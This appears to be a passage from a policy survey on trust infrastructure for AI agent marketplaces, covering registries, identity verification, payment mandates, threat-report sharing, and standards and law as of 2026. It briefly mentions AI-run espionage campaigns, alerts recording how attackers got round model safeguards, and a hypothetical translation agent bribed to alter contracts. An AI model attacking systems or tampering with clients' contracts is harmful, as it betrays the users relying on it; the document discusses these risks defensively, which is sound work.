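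Zhou's records contain only fingerprints of the messages. In a dispute, the company could show the contract to an arbitrator, who could check it against the record. This seems the most practical arrangement for contracts, although other clients would have to rely on the arbitrator's decision.

Somebody also has to run the registry that holds these decisions. Chishti and colleagues don't trust any single operator to keep the log in a fully decentralised marketplace, because signatures show that entries are authentic but don't stop the operator from deleting entries. They would anchor the log on a blockchain. Tomašev and colleagues doubt that central registries can scale, and prefer decentralised markets where agents bid for advertised jobs.

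In SAGA, a central provider enforces the rules. *Trust Without Trusting* (2026) considers this design strong within one organisation's domain but rejects it for a wider network, because everyone would need to trust the same provider. In *Achieving a Secure AI Agent Ecosystem*, Nichols, Nevo and Greaves (2025) propose a common system only for verifying identities, while different marketplaces keep their own reputation scores. An agent could then keep its identity when a marketplace closed or changed its scoring formula.

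### Curated registries or open entry

Supporters of curation want someone to check providers before they can do harm. The American Arbitration Association's *Identity Trust and the Legal Foundations of Agentic Commerce* argues that tedious steps in online commerce, such as presenting identification and waiting for approval, used to deter fraud by making it laborious. Agents can now produce identities, documents and fake histories in bulk. On this view, a registry has to restore some of that difficulty by verifying who is behind each agent.

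The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), which Google, PayPal and others introduced in 2025, follows this approach in its early stage by using lists of approved participants. Each payment also comes with a signed mandate that records what the user authorised, such as a spending limit. The mandate shows what authority the agent had, but not whether it had good reasons for a purchase.

"Verified" can mean very little, though. The IETF draft *AGTP-TRUST* (2026) reserves payments and chains of delegation for verified agents, but one of the three ways to become verified is to prove control of an internet domain, and domains are cheap. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026) proposes a much stricter standard, under which an identity should link the operator, the service address, the software version, the authority to spend money, the permitted tasks and evidence of past behaviour.

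Supporters of open entry think the danger lies in approved lists themselves. In an early draft, the stated purpose of ERC-8004 is to let agents from different organisations deal with one another "without pre-existing trust", so that an open-ended economy can develop. Safeguards would increase with the value at risk, so diagnosing a patient would require more of them than ordering a pizza. A small developer could then start with low-value jobs without anyone's permission. Hu and Rong recommend strong credentials for risky work, but they also acknowledge that approved lists slow newcomers down and may concentrate power in the platforms that maintain them.

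The open approach has produced fewer practical results. ERC-8004 attracted a huge number of registrations but few informative ratings, and *Blockchain Empowered Trustworthy Agent Networks* (2026) finds that most work on open trust infrastructure still consists of proposals, local protocols and single prototypes.

The two sides disagree less than they seem to, because a registry can be open while its users are selective. Hu and Rong would tolerate pseudonyms for minor tasks but generally require a legal entity that a client can pursue for the most serious ones. That division seems sensible for the company in the example, which can let any agent translate a press release. For a confidential contract, the company is better off with a provider that has a verified legal identity, assets and a place where it can be sued than with an unknown provider that has a flawless attestation.

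### Sharing threat reports

Verified identities are more useful if companies tell one another when something goes wrong. In 2025, Nichols and colleagues called for sharing AI-specific threat intelligence, and Mittelsteadt and colleagues have since made two detailed proposals.

One proposal is a common standard for public alerts about attacking agents. AI companies already publish such reports, but often late and without the details that defenders need. Some name only a product, such as Gemini or Claude Code, and not the model version. Anthropic reported that AI had carried out 80–90% of one espionage campaign but didn't explain how it measured that share. Under the proposed standard, an alert would describe the exact model, the harness, the methods used to get round safeguards, and the attacker's tools and tactics. Internet addresses would have low priority because an agent can easily change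 them.

The other proposal is an Agentic Cybersecurity Exchange, where AI developers and cloud companies would pool signs of attacks. One attacker may use several companies' models and servers, so that no single company could recognise the attack alone. The closest precedent is the Global Signal Exchange, which pools signs of fraud. It has grown from 40 million signals to more than 700 million, and about 60% of the signals it shares are new to the recipient.

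The raw data may include users' conversations with a model, and companies fear legal liability for sharing them. Members of a small group are more likely to trust one another and share data, but they see fewer attacks. Fees could keep the exchange running but would exclude some who need its warnings. Attackers can also read public alerts and adapt.

Both proposals concern agents that break into computer systems. They probably wouldn't cover a translation agent that takes bribes to alter contracts, so its victims would still depend on marketplaces and one another.

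### Standards and law by late 2026

A2A and AP2 define how agents describe themselves and how users authorise payments, but neither standardises reputation scores or deposits. Many proposals aim to fill this gap, but they are unfinished. *AGTP-TRUST* is a draft. Sharif's framework, also a draft, separates identity, authorisation, attestation, evidence and trust because current practice confuses them, but it is informational and defines no protocol. *InterSAGE* (2026), which proposes its own protocol suite, finds that agents still lack a common layer for identity, authorisation and accountability.

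Governments have gone a little further. *Trust Without Trusting* cites Singapore's voluntary framework for AI agents, published in January 2026, which calls for verifiable identities and audit trails. It also cites the European Union's AI Act, which is binding and has rules on human oversight and cybersecurity. Zhou adds the Act's rules on record-keeping, conformity assessment and monitoring after a product's release. These rules all apply to systems that the Act classes as high-risk, and the uses it lists probably don't include translating ordinary supply contracts.
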